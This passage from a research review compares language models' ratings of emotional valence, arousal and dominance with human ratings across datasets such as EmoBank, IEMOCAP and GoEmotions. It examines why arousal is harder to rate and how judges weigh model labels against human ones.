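Shapouri's study is the only one in the table that tested a prompt with examples on EmoBank and then used that prompt to measure the emotion in news headlines. Its arousal correlation of .51 is the highest for any prompted model in the table, but it comes from only 300 sentences. The 95% confidence interval runs from about .42 to .59, which includes the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, so the study is weak evidence that examples help with arousal.

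The newest models in the table, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small and low-priced. None of these studies tested the largest models of 2026.

By the rough estimate given earlier, a single EmoBank worker's reader ratings correlate with the average of the other four workers' ratings at about .57 for valence, .31 for arousal and .26 for dominance. GPT-4.1's correlations are well above all three, so it would predict the workers' average better than one more worker would. If the published agreement figures don't need the correction used in that estimate, a worker's correlations are .74, .60 and .57, and GPT-4.1 is ahead only on valence.

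### Why two studies from 2026 disagree

For valence, GPT-4.1 reached .79 in Ono and colleagues' study, while the best model that Inoshita and colleagues tested reached .67. For arousal, the figures were .48 and .34.

The choice of models probably explains little of this. GPT-5 mini, an earlier small model from the same company as GPT-5.4-mini, scored .76 for valence in the Japanese study even without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, from a different company, scored almost the same as GPT-5.4-mini. Since both models scored about .1 below GPT-5 mini, the sentences and prompt they shared are the likelier cause.

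The selection of sentences should have raised the correlations in one respect. Inoshita and colleagues covered the range of valence, and the human ratings had the standard deviation of 0.48 to 0.68 points mentioned earlier. For the standard test set, the spread can be worked out from the results of the trained model of Ono and colleagues. They report a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.200 for valence, and an R² of .663. R² is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the human ratings, so

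s_y = 0.200 / √(1 − .663) ≈ 0.34

The same calculation gives 0.25 for arousal and 0.21 for dominance. If the spread in valence rose from 0.34 to 0.48, the lowest figure for the selected sample, and GPT-4.1's errors stayed the same size, its correlation would rise from .79 to about .87.

Inoshita and colleagues also selected the sample by how much the workers disagreed, which has the opposite effect. They sorted the sentences into groups by the standard deviation of the individual ratings, with cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.7, and drew from each group. When five ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, their average typically misses the average of a very large group of raters by about 0.31 points, which is nearly as large as the spread of valence in the standard test set. No model can predict this chance variation, so having more of it in the sample lowers the correlation.

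Chance probably also explains part of the wide spread of dominance in the selected sample. The spread was at least 0.48 there and about 0.21 in the test set, and choosing sentences across the range of valence is unlikely to have doubled it. The two teams may also have calculated the human averages differently, since Inoshita and colleagues worked from the individual ratings.

The prompt's effect is harder to judge. In the study of Singapore English mentioned earlier, rewording the prompt changed GPT-4's valence correlation by more than the gap here. Settling the question would require running one model with both prompts on both sets of sentences, which neither team did. The sentences seem more likely to be the main cause, because chance variation in the human averages would lower the correlations for every model.

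Ono and colleagues' figure of 8,000 test sentences also conflicts with their own description of the data, which has 8,000 sentences for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Mukherjee and colleagues give the exact numbers as 8,062, 1,000 and 1,000. Either Ono and colleagues reported the number of training sentences as the number of test sentences, or the models rated the training sentences. Neither would invalidate the correlations, because the researchers didn't train GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini on any of these sentences, but the number of sentences rated does affect the correlations' precision. With 1,000 sentences, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's arousal correlation runs from about .43 to .53, and with 8,000 from about .46 to .50. Both intervals are well above the .34 in the other study.

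### Models trained on EmoBank

Ono and colleagues offer the fairest comparison between prompting and training, because they did both. Their trained model combines six versions of RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, by taking their median. They trained each version first on a collection of people's descriptions of emotional events, then on EmoBank. They also trained some versions on sentences with extreme emotion that a language model had written. The combined model beat the best prompted result by .04 for valence, .06 for arousal and .05 for dominance. The comparison still slightly favours the trained model, because they picked it from eight candidates based on the candidates' scores on the test sentences.

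Trained models have another advantage in the table. Park and colleagues compared their model ratings with EmoBank's combined scores, a weighted average of the reader and writer ratings, which draws on up to ten people per sentence instead of five. If the two perspectives measure nearly the same thing, doubling the number of raters makes the averages more reliable and, for arousal, raises the lower estimate of the highest possible correlation from about .74 to about .84. A prompted model compared with five reader ratings can therefore look worse than a trained one even if its ratings are equally good.

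A model doesn't need to train on EmoBank's ratings to achieve much of what a trained model does. Park and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on tweets with labels such as joy and anger, then had it rate EmoBank sentences. They took each label's position from the NRC VAD word list, where "joy" has a valence of .980 and "sad" .225. The model learned to predict the probability of each label for a text, with a larger penalty for labels further from the correct one on the scale. Its valence rating was the average of the labels' valences, weighted by those probabilities. The model reached .715 for valence, .319 for arousal and .308 for dominance. Liu and colleagues also trained without EmoBank, using tweets with human scores for valence and emotion intensity. Their 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached .726, .332 and .218.

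Both results are close to GPT-4's, and training on EmoBank adds about another .1 for valence. Part of that gain probably comes from rating ordinary prose better, but part must come from learning how one group of workers rated under one set of instructions, for example how rarely their averages leave the middle of the scale.

Training a model takes little computing time once the human ratings exist. Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, trained RoBERTa-Large on EmoBank in about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Without human ratings for texts like their own, users can usually prompt a model but not train one.

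The BERT model that Niu and colleagues trained on EmoBank had a valence correlation of .321, less than half the .804 that Mukherjee and colleagues got from a RoBERTa model of similar size. The sample can't explain the difference, because it favoured strongly emotional sentences, which should raise the correlation. Something probably went wrong in training. The model was still improving after 10 passes through the data, so Niu and colleagues extended training to 30. They conclude that GPT-4 significantly outperforms fine-tuned BERT in correlation, which is true of their BERT model but not of trained models in general.

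Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026) report an even weaker baseline in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*. They trained a separate RoBERTa model for each dimension on 706 short phrases, and its concordance correlation with human ratings was .008 for valence and 0 for arousal. They attribute this to RoBERTa lacking the flexibility for graded ratings, but the EmoBank results contradict that explanation, since RoBERTa does well there with more training data. Anyone who reads that a prompted model beats a trained one should check whether the trained model's valence score is close to .8.

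### Qwen3-8B, with the smallest errors and the lowest correlations

Inoshita and colleagues' four prompted models rank in nearly opposite orders by mean absolute error and by correlation. The table gives this error in points on EmoBank's five-point scale.

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.514 | 0.616 | 0.405 | 0.512 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.488 | 0.643 | 0.511 | 0.548 |
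| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.444 | 0.514 | 0.395 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.342 | 0.412 |

Qwen3-8B has the lowest overall error but the lowest correlation with human ratings on every dimension. Its lower overall error comes from arousal and dominance. On valence, where the models distinguish best between sentences, its error is larger than those of Llama and Claude Haiku.

As described earlier, Qwen3-8B's ratings varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 to 0.34 points. Its arousal ratings had a correlation of only .19 with the human averages, so they account for less than 4% of the variance in those averages.

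GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 ordered the sentences by arousal much better than Qwen3-8B did, but their ratings were off by 0.62 and 0.64 points, more than if they had given every sentence the average human rating. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for BERT, that constant answer would be off by only about 0.54 points, even if arousal had the widest spread of the three dimensions, 0.68 points. The two models' larger errors mean that their average rating, the spread of their ratings, or both differed from people's.

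GPT-5.4-mini's ratings need correcting before use on EmoBank's scale, but their order matches the human ratings more closely than the order of Qwen3-8B's ratings does. Adjusting the average and spread of Qwen3-8B's ratings cannot improve that match, because it does not change their order.

### Few studies report concordance

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) would reflect both problems in one number, but Liu et al., Niu et al., Ono et al. and Inoshita et al. don't report it. The CCC estimated earlier for GPT-4's valence ratings is roughly .47 to .58.

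Kim reports CCC for models trained on EmoBank. The RoBERTa-Large model had .79 for valence and .55 for arousal on the validation sentences, and a second model, DeBERTa, had .82 for valence. These values are close to the Pearson correlations of similar trained models, because training on human ratings also teaches a model their average and spread. Kim needed accurate values, not just the correct order, to train a chatbot to write replies with a requested valence and arousal.

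CCC results for prompted models come from other kinds of text. In the next table, the phrases are from Fabozzi and colleagues and the dialogues are from *Beyond Text*.

| Texts | Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | GPT-4, zero-shot | .93 | .54 | – |
| Short phrases | GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | .89 | .34 | – |
| Short phrases | Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | .97 | .74 | – |
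| Acted dialogues | GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | .60 | .34 | .15 |
| Acted dialogues | GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | .63 | .36 | .12 |
| Acted dialogues | GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | .66 | .39 | .30 |
| Acted dialogues | GPT-5-mini, few-shot | .67 | .34 | .30 |
| Acted dialogues | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | .78 | .47 | .44 |

GPT-4's .93 for valence is far higher than any EmoBank result, probably because of the texts. ChatGPT wrote more than 2,000 conversational phrases to cover a range of emotions, and Fabozzi and colleagues kept 1,177 varied ones. A phrase that a language model wrote to express an emotion is easy to place on a valence scale, and many of these phrases are strongly pleasant or unpleasant. Two trained raters went through a detailed guide together on a video call, then scored each phrase from −100 to 100 for valence and from 0 to 100 for arousal. The test used 295 phrases. GPT-4o-mini still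 reached only .34 for arousal, so clear texts and trained raters were not enough to produce a close match on that scale.

The dialogues are closer to ordinary use. Ten actors performed them in pairs, and several people rated each line from 1 to 5. For each line, the models received the transcript, up to 12 preceding lines, and a written description of the speaker's volume, pitch and speed. The test dialogues came from two actors whose lines did not appear in training. Rated examples slightly raised the CCC for valence for both GPT models but lowered GPT-5-mini's CCC for arousal from .39 to .34, another sign that examples don't reliably improve arousal ratings. The fine-tuned Llama models did best on all three dimensions. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, was nearly as good on valence as the one with 70 billion (.77 against .78), which suggests that training on ratings of these dialogues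 mattered more than size.

### Ratings of single words

Prompted models match human ratings much better on single words. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of the ANEW words correlated with human ratings at .90 for valence and .79 for arousal. The researchers kept close to the instructions from the original human studies, asked for only a number, and told the model to use the whole scale. They ran GPT-4o 20 times at a temperature of 1, treated each run as one participant, and averaged the results.

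The .90 correlation for valence agrees with what Martínez and colleagues found on the longer list by Warriner and colleagues. Word lists tend to produce high correlations, and some of the agreement may be recall, since ANEW has circulated since 1999. The researchers also dropped from the comparison every word that triggered a model's content filter, and those words are likely to be among the most unpleasant or most exciting.

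GPT-4o did even better on the intensity of five named emotions, such as happiness and fear, with correlations from .89 to .93. The same study also covered four smaller models and two sets of photographs. Across all models and materials, correlations were highest for happiness (.86 to .91) and lowest for arousal (.59 to .81).

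## Why arousal is harder to rate than valence

GPT-4.1's ratings of EmoBank sentences correlated with the human averages at .79 for valence but only .48 for arousal, and other models show a similar gap. One possible reason is that people agree less about arousal, which makes their averages noisier. The sentences may also give few clues to arousal, or differ too little in it. Models may also understand arousal differently from the human raters. Results on other kinds of text and speech help distinguish these explanations, because the gap nearly disappears in some of them and reverses in others.

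### Human raters agree less about arousal

The acted dialogues in *Beyond Text* come from a public dataset called IEMOCAP. Its raters agreed far more about valence than about arousal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was .680 for valence, .304 for arousal and .271 for dominance. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings picked from anywhere in the dataset. For rating scales, researchers usually take the squared difference as the disagreement. An alpha of 1 means that raters always agree. An alpha of 0 means that two ratings of one line differ as much as ratings of two unrelated lines.

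Alpha calculated this way is close to the reliability of a single rater, so it limits how well any model can correlate with the average rating. If two people rated each line, the limits for IEMOCAP are about .90 for valence and .68 for arousal. If three did, they are about .93 and .75. *Beyond Text* attributes the models' weaker arousal scores to this difference in agreement. But even its fine-tuned Llama models reached a concordance correlation of only .44 to .48 for arousal, well below either limit. An earlier system that analysed the recordings as well as the words reached .74, so the Llama models missed a good deal that can be predicted in the human arousal ratings.

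Disagreement among raters explains even less of the gap on EmoBank. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of .34 for valence and .25 for arousal. With five raters per sentence, that limits a model's correlation with the average human rating to about .85 for valence and .79 for arousal. GPT-4.1 comes close to the limit for valence but reaches only about 60% of the limit for arousal. If people had agreed about arousal as well as they did about valence, GPT-4.1's correlation for arousal would rise by about .04, which is a small part of the .31 gap. These limits are rough, because the paper counts ten ratings per sentence and so apparently combines the reader and writer perspectives.

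People agree less about arousal than about valence in some studies, but not all. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports an alpha of .495 for arousal and .585 for valence among three annotators of customer service chats. *EMOVOME* (2024), in which people rated voice messages, reports a Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters of .08 to .41 for arousal and .61 to .75 for valence. For music, however, *Predicting emotion from music videos* (2022) found more agreement about arousal (.41) than about valence (.24), possibly because tempo and pitch are easy to notice.

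### A transcript leaves out the voice

Lindevelt and colleagues tested how much of the emotion in speech survives in a transcript. They had eight open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, rate transcripts of 162 podcast segments. The human ratings came from people who had heard the recordings. The table compares the best language model on each dimension with an audio model that received only the sound.

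| Correlation with listeners' ratings | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model, transcript only | .604 | .306 | .088 |
| Audio model, recording only | .646 | .772 | .640 |

The transcript was nearly as useful as the recording for rating valence. For arousal, the audio model did far better than the language models on ratings from the same podcast collection, so disagreement among the listeners can't explain the language models' low score. The comparison favours the audio model somewhat, because its developers trained it on other podcasts from that collection, and Lindevelt and colleagues tested it on the full set of test recordings. They also report higher figures for the language models, .630 for valence and .384 for arousal, but these measure agreement with the audio model's ratings rather than people's.

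Lindevelt and colleagues then tried audiobooks and TED talks. These have no human ratings, so they used the audio model's ratings as the standard. They ran the models once on the segment alone and once with surrounding text, which was the preceding passage for audiobooks and the sentences before and after for talks. The table shows the models' correlations with this standard, averaged over all eight.

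| Texts | Valence, segment alone | Valence, with context | Arousal, segment alone | Arousal, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | .72 | .64 | .35 | .37 |
| TED talks | .61 | .58 | .25 | .22 |

Context raised the arousal correlation of the two largest models on audiobooks, for example from .33 to .42 for Llama 3.3 70B, but lowered it for both on talks. It lowered the average valence correlation in both genres. This is weak evidence about context in general, because the audio model that supplies the reference ratings receives only the segment. Context might help a language model match human readers without bringing it closer to the audio model's ratings.

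The IEMOCAP results also suggest that speakers convey much of their arousal through their voices. *Beyond Text* lists earlier systems that used the recordings, and the table compares two of them with results given earlier. The values are concordance correlations.

| System | Input | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | transcript and a description of the voice | .66 | .39 | .30 |
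| Fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B | transcript and a description of the voice | .78 | .47 | .44 |
| System from 2024 | audio | .24 | .57 | .41 |
| System from 2025 | audio and text | .60 | .74 | .60 |

The audio-only system did better on arousal than on valence, while the language models did better on valence. The language models' prompts described the voice in words from "very low" to "very high", but these descriptions evidently don't replace the sound. The systems may not all have used the same test lines, so small differences in the table mean little.

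One result contradicts this pattern. *Quantifying Valence and Arousal in Text with Multilingual Pre-trained Transformers* (Mendes and Martins, 2023) reports a Pearson correlation of .656 for arousal and .469 for valence, using a model trained only on IEMOCAP transcripts. Such a large advantage for arousal is surprising in a model without audio. Mendes and Martins split the lines at random, so lines from the same dialogues were in both training and test data, but this should have helped with valence too. One of the studies may have mixed up the two scales.

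### Words can carry arousal, but often don't

The lack of audio can't explain the gap on EmoBank, because its workers, like the models, only read the sentences. Words may instead signal arousal less clearly than valence. Inoshita and colleagues argue that models do well on emotions that people name outright and badly on those that readers have to infer. In their test on labeled Reddit comments, the rank correlation between models and people was .63 to .76 for gratitude, which often comes with the word "thank", but .06 to .18 for realization. Across all 28 labels, a score for how clearly words signal an emotion correlated at .51 with how well models matched people. Inoshita and colleagues extend the argument to EmoBank, where they regard valence as the dimension that words signal most clearly. They did not calculate the score for valence or arousal, so the extension is plausible but untested.

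Simple features of the text are enough to predict arousal in Facebook posts. For *Modelling Valence and Arousal in Facebook posts*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) had two annotators with psychology training rate 2,895 posts from 1 to 9. The annotators agreed more about arousal than about valence (.827 against .768). A program that only counted words and punctuation marks also predicted arousal better than valence (.85 against .65). The number of exclamation marks alone correlated with arousal at .773.

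Some of this success may come from how the annotators judged arousal. They gave "Blessed with a baby boy today ..." a 2 and "IS SUPER STRESSED AND ITS JUST THE SECOND MONTH OF SCHOOL" a 7. The birth of a child is a major event, so they seem to have judged the style of the post more than the event it described. If so, a program that counts exclamation marks uses the same clue as the annotators.

Lyngbaek and colleagues applied the same method to Facebook posts and to EmoBank, which includes essays, travel guides and news. They used a program that represents each sentence as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for high-rated and for low-rated sentences, and scored every sentence by its position along the line from one average to the other. For valence, the rank correlation with human ratings was about .70 on both datasets. For arousal, it was .65 on the Facebook posts but only .36 on EmoBank,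 whose texts rarely use exclamation marks.

### Most texts vary little in arousal

EmoBank's sentences differ less in arousal than in valence, which lowers the correlation for arousal. Mendes and Martins trained one model on 34 datasets in 13 languages, so its results are easier to compare than those of separate studies. The table shows the standard deviation of the human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for four of the English datasets. The EmoTales sentences come from folk tales.

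| Texts | Spread of valence | Spread of arousal | r, valence | r, arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank | .09 | .06 | .736 | .440 |
| EmoTales | .15 | .12 | .560 | .405 |
| Facebook posts | .15 | .25 | .797 | .776 |
| ANET | .33 | .22 | .920 | .859 |

The model did much better on arousal in the two datasets where arousal varied most. Low variation also makes the model worse at rating valence. In one set of Mandarin texts, the valence ratings had a spread of only .06, and the model did worse on valence than on arousal (.517 against .720).

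On ANET's strongly emotional sentences, the gap between valence and arousal can almost vanish, even for a model working from instructions. Lindevelt and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's ratings correlated with the human ones at .966 for valence and .929 for arousal. Smaller models had more trouble with arousal. Qwen2 7B reached .950 for valence but only .553 for arousal. ANET dates from 2007, so some models may have seen its ratings in training, although that would probably have helped with both dimensions.

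*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) reports similar results for texts whose ratings a model is less likely to have memorised. Tak and Gratch used 200 short stories, each written to suggest one of 20 emotions without mentioning the character's reaction. In one, a student does badly on a quiz because the teacher forgot to assign the reading. GPT-4 rated each story eight times, and its average ratings correlated with people's at .963 for valence and .846 for arousal.

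The formula given earlier for a narrower range of texts shows how much of the gap between valence and arousal could come from how much the ratings vary. Llama 3.3 70B's errors on ANET were about .08 for both dimensions on the scale from 0 to 1. If its errors on EmoBank were the same size, its correlations there would be about .71 for valence and .57 for arousal. The gap would grow from .04 on ANET's strongly emotional texts to .14 on EmoBank's mostly neutral ones, even though the model's errors were no larger.

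Llama 3.1 8B provides a partial check on this calculation, because two studies tested it on ANET and on EmoBank. From its ANET results (.924 for valence and .846 for arousal), the formula predicts correlations of about .55 and .40 on EmoBank. Inoshita and colleagues measured .56 and .23, so the prediction is right for valence but far too high for arousal. Their sentences also varied more than EmoBank as a whole, which should have made both correlations higher than predicted.

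In EmoBank's standard test set, the human arousal ratings have a spread of about 0.25 points, against 0.34 for valence. If arousal had varied as much as valence and GPT-4.1's errors had stayed the same, its correlation with the human arousal ratings would have risen from .48 to about .60. By this estimate, the smaller variation accounts for a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4.1's arousal and valence correlations. This overlaps with the effect of rater disagreement, since alpha also falls when texts are similar to one another.

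The choice of texts matters even when researchers look at what happens inside a model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) searched the internal activity of two open models, Gemma and Apertus, for patterns that track valence and arousal as the models process stories. The pattern for arousal was generally weaker than the one for valence. It correlated with arousal at .21 or less on stories written by Apertus and at .43 or more on stories written by Gemma, whichever model processed them. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of excitement.

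### Arousal, strength of feeling and negativity

When a prompt asks how excited an emotion is, a model might instead rate how strong or unpleasant it is. Researchers also often merge arousal with strength. Licht's prompt for rating speeches defined arousal as "the degree of emotional activation or intensity", and the Facebook annotators rated arousal as intensity.

People tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant texts as more arousing than neutral ones, as they do with single words. Lyngbaek and colleagues confirmed this for EmoBank. These ratings form a V when plotted against valence, which *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* (2023) describes as a common finding. Models can reproduce this pattern, as in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, where GPT-4o's ratings of photographs formed a V much like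 people's.

This makes the high scores on ANET harder to interpret. If its exciting sentences are mostly very pleasant or very unpleasant, a model that rated only the strength of the feeling would also get a high correlation for arousal. Lindevelt and colleagues' prompt defined arousal only as a scale from 0 (low) to 1 (high), so the models could have rated strength of feeling instead.

Among clearly emotional texts, how strongly positive or negative a text is would be a poor substitute for its arousal. The correlation between valence and arousal was only .085 in Facebook posts with a valence of 6.5 or more, and −.047 in posts rated 3.5 or lower. Negativity would be an even worse substitute, because the pleasant posts had higher average arousal than the unpleasant ones (4.68 against 3.85).

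Models may judge arousal differently from people. Tak and Gratch examined which features of a story predicted its arousal rating. People's ratings rose with the risk in the situation and the pressure on the character, while GPT-4's rose with risk but did not change significantly with pressure. People's ratings also had a peak at the high end that GPT-4's lacked. Neither finding shows that GPT-4 rated strength or negativity instead of arousal.

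The emotion-label errors in *Beyond Text* support the same conclusion. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini labelled 75% of the angry lines as frustrated, and GPT-5-mini mislabelled 60% this way. The fine-tuned Llama models, given the same kind of input, did so for 28% to 37%. Anger is usually the more excited of the two emotions, so the prompted models seem to have underestimated how agitated the speakers were. Training reduced the error without adding any sound, so the missing voice can't be the only cause. The Llama models may simply have learned where these raters drew the line between anger and frustration.

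The evidence for negativity is more indirect. Three of the four models Inoshita and colleagues tested, all except Qwen3-8B, chose "disapproval" for Reddit comments 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did. A model that overestimates negative emotion could also rate arousal too high, but Inoshita and colleagues did not test whether the two errors occur together.

### How to separate the explanations

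On EmoBank, variation and rater disagreement together explain at most about half of the gap. The rest comes from sentences that give few clues to arousal, from models that misjudge it, or from both, and we can't tell from these studies how much each contributes. For speech, the main cause is probably that the text leaves out the voice.

EmoBank's public ratings make a simple first test possible. For each sentence, a researcher can calculate how far the human valence rating is from 3, the neutral midpoint, then check whether this distance correlates more strongly with a model's arousal ratings than with people's. If it does, the model is partly rating strength of feeling. Running the same sentences with two prompts, one asking about calm and excitement and the other about intensity, would show whether the wording can correct this.

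To find out whether the words convey arousal, researchers need people to rate the podcast transcripts without hearing the recordings. Twenty readers per transcript would be enough for reliable averages, even if two readers' ratings correlate at only .25. If the readers' averages correlate with the listeners' no better than the language models' ratings did (about .3), the transcripts lack the information. If the readers do much better, the words contain information about arousal that the models miss.

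A third test would remove the effect of variation by using texts whose arousal ratings vary as much as their valence ratings and don't depend on how strong the feeling is. The texts would include quiet despair and calm happiness as well as panic and elation, and about twenty people would rate each one. If a model still did clearly worse on arousal than on valence, neither flat sentences nor unreliable averages could be the reason.

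## What to make of disagreement between models and people

All the scores so far treat the mean human rating, or the label most people chose, as correct and count any difference from it as the model's error. But people also misread sentences, click carelessly and differ in how they distinguish similar emotions. To find out whether the human or the model answer fits a disputed text better, researchers can show both answers to new people without saying where each came from.

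### New judges often prefer the model's labels

When Niu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a fine-tuned BERT model, they drew 500 texts from each of three sets with human emotion labels. The sets were ISEAR, in which people describe events that made them feel one of seven emotions; a set of tweets with 11 possible labels; and GoEmotions, with 28. Whenever GPT-4's labels and the human ones had nothing in common, two students from a group of four at the University of Michigan picked the answer that described the emotion better.

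Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*. They collected almost 3,000 judgments on 990 texts, usually three per text, from 59 native speakers of American English recruited online. This time they left out only the texts that both sources labeled identically. The table shows how often the judges preferred GPT-4's answer.

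| Texts | Labels allowed per text | Four students | 59 online judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | one of 7 | 62.3% | 60.7% |
| Tweets | any of 11 | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| GoEmotions | any of 28 | 71.1% | 66.4% |

Most judges shared the preference for GPT-4's labels. Every student chose them on at least 64% of the texts, and 53 of the 59 online judges chose them more often than the human labels. The online judges also rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 7. They rated the human labels 3 or lower in 24.3% of cases, compared with 15.1% for GPT-4's labels.

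GPT-4 looked much worse than BERT when compared with the human labels in GoEmotions, with an F1 score of .375 against .521. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. BERT had been trained on labels from the same annotators, so it had learned their habits, including any mistakes they made regularly.

The result for valence ratings was far weaker. People can't easily judge whether 2.8 or 3.3 is the better rating for a sentence, so Niu and colleagues looked for pairs of EmoBank sentences that GPT-4 and the human averages put in opposite orders, each by more than one standard deviation. The students then chose the more pleasant sentence in each pair, and they agreed with GPT-4 56% of the time. Niu and colleagues don't report how many judgments this figure is based on. With fewer than about 270, it would not be reliably different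 from chance. EmoBank's averages may also be harder to improve on than emotion labels, because one careless worker can shift an average of five ratings only a little.

A small test of numerical empathy scores favoured the model much more clearly. For *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), three of the researchers looked at the 20 essays on which online workers' scores and a language model's differed most, and chose the score they preferred without knowing which was the model's. The majority preferred the model's score for 18 essays, though one researcher dissented on 10 of those. Careless workers are a likely cause of such large gaps, so the test shows that the model can expose gross errors, but it offers little evidence about ordinary disagreements of half a point.

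### A preference is weak evidence of accuracy

Judges may simply prefer longer lists, since a list of three emotions is more likely to include a fitting word than a list of one. Neither study controlled for this. List length can't explain the result on ISEAR, though, where both sources gave one label and judges still preferred GPT-4's about 61% of the time. On GoEmotions, where the preference was strongest, length may explain some of that preference.

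Judges may favor fluent wording too. Niu and colleagues also had GPT-4 describe the emotion in its own words, and the students compared these descriptions with the labels GPT-4 had picked from the fixed list. They preferred the descriptions on 65.4% of the ISEAR texts and 73.8% of the tweets, but on only 55.2% of the GoEmotions texts, which have the longest list of labels. Niu and colleagues conclude that short lists often lack the right word. The results fit that explanation, but a phrase written for a particular text may also read better than a word from a list.

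A more basic objection is that the judges never learned what the writers felt. In ISEAR, the human label is the writer's own report. According to the follow-up, GPT-4 labelled 260 of these texts as sadness when the writers had reported anger, and made the opposite mistake only 27 times. A judge who prefers "sadness" for such a text may be right about how it sounds but wrong about what the writer felt. The writer's label is therefore better evidence for research on writers' feelings, though the judges' choices count as a few more human opinions in research on readers' impressions.

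The judges also disagreed with one another a great deal. For texts whose emotion the online judges felt confident about, two judges preferred the same source 59.2% of the time, and three did so 40.5% of the time. If each judge had picked GPT-4 at random 62% of the time, those figures would have been about 53% and 29%, so the judges agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Their votes show a tendency over hundreds of texts but hardly settle which label is right for any one text.

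The percentages also apply only to texts that GPT-4 and the writers labeled differently, which in ISEAR were 124 of about 480. If the judges' votes are taken at face value, GPT-4's label was better for about 16% of all texts, the writer's was better for about 10%, and the labels matched for the rest. This small advantage for GPT-4 is far from showing that human labels are generally wrong.

The result of a comparison can also depend on who supplies the human labels. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 students, none of them native speakers of English, labelled evaluative sentences in TED talks. A linguist experienced with the labelling scheme labelled a sample of 440 sentences. The models did best when measured against the linguist, while the students did not agree well with one another. A researcher with only the students' labels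 would have underestimated the models.

Model ratings can also be closer to those of the less informed group. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared models' emotion labels for texts in African American English with labels from people inside and outside the community. The better models' labels were usually closer to the outsiders', except on "love".

### Models agree with people about as well as people do with each other

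Researchers can check whether a model differs from people more than people differ from one another, without deciding who is right. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, did this for 14 published studies in political science. For each study they took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, and 100 random texts. The three, all PhD students, answered separately and without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language models received the same written instructions.

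The table shows the average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The models' figures leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did much worse.

| Studies | People with people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | .61 | .47 to .64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | .28 | .29 to .44 |

People and models had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues sorted the texts by whether two of the three human raters agreed, then compared each model with the third. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the third rater on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and on 66% of the texts where they didn't. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided people.

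Much of this disagreement came from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, alpha among the three people rose from about .27 to .64. Several recent models reached alphas of .54 to .64 with people, though two small models got worse. The researchers also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the PhD students less than the models did. This matters for EmoBank, whose ratings also come from online workers, although averaging five ratings removes part of the error.

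The study supports the view that a model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one person. But it offers very little evidence about rating emotion. Only one of the 14 questions, whether a passage used emotive rhetoric, concerned emotion, and none asked for a rating on a scale. On the emotive rhetoric question, alpha among the three people was −.022, and any two of them gave the same answer 53% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. A model can't usefully match people who agree no better than chance.

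The three human coders also had no training or practice round, so their agreement is an easy standard to match. Nakamura and colleagues note that a trained team would probably do better. The researchers wrote most of the instructions from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, which could have produced wording that suits language models. But their results were similar in three studies for which they had the original, more detailed instructions.

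A model can agree with people as closely as they agree with each other and still make a different kind of error. Suppose people's valence ratings scatter randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average squared difference between two people is then 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. Now suppose a model has no random error but rates every text 0.5 points too unpleasant. Its average squared difference from any one person is also 0.5. But when ratings are averaged over many texts, people's random errors nearly cancel, while the model's average is still half a point too unpleasant.

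### Models match named emotions best and find too much disapproval

Consistent errors of this kind occur in emotion labels. Inoshita and colleagues collected 640,000 answers, half of which were labels for 2,000 GoEmotions comments. They compared how often people and models chose each label. The table gives the difference in percentage points, where a positive number means the model chose the label more often.

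| Label | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | +18 | +16 | +27 | +2 |
| Annoyance | +10 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| Anger | +7 | +4 | +13 | +2 |
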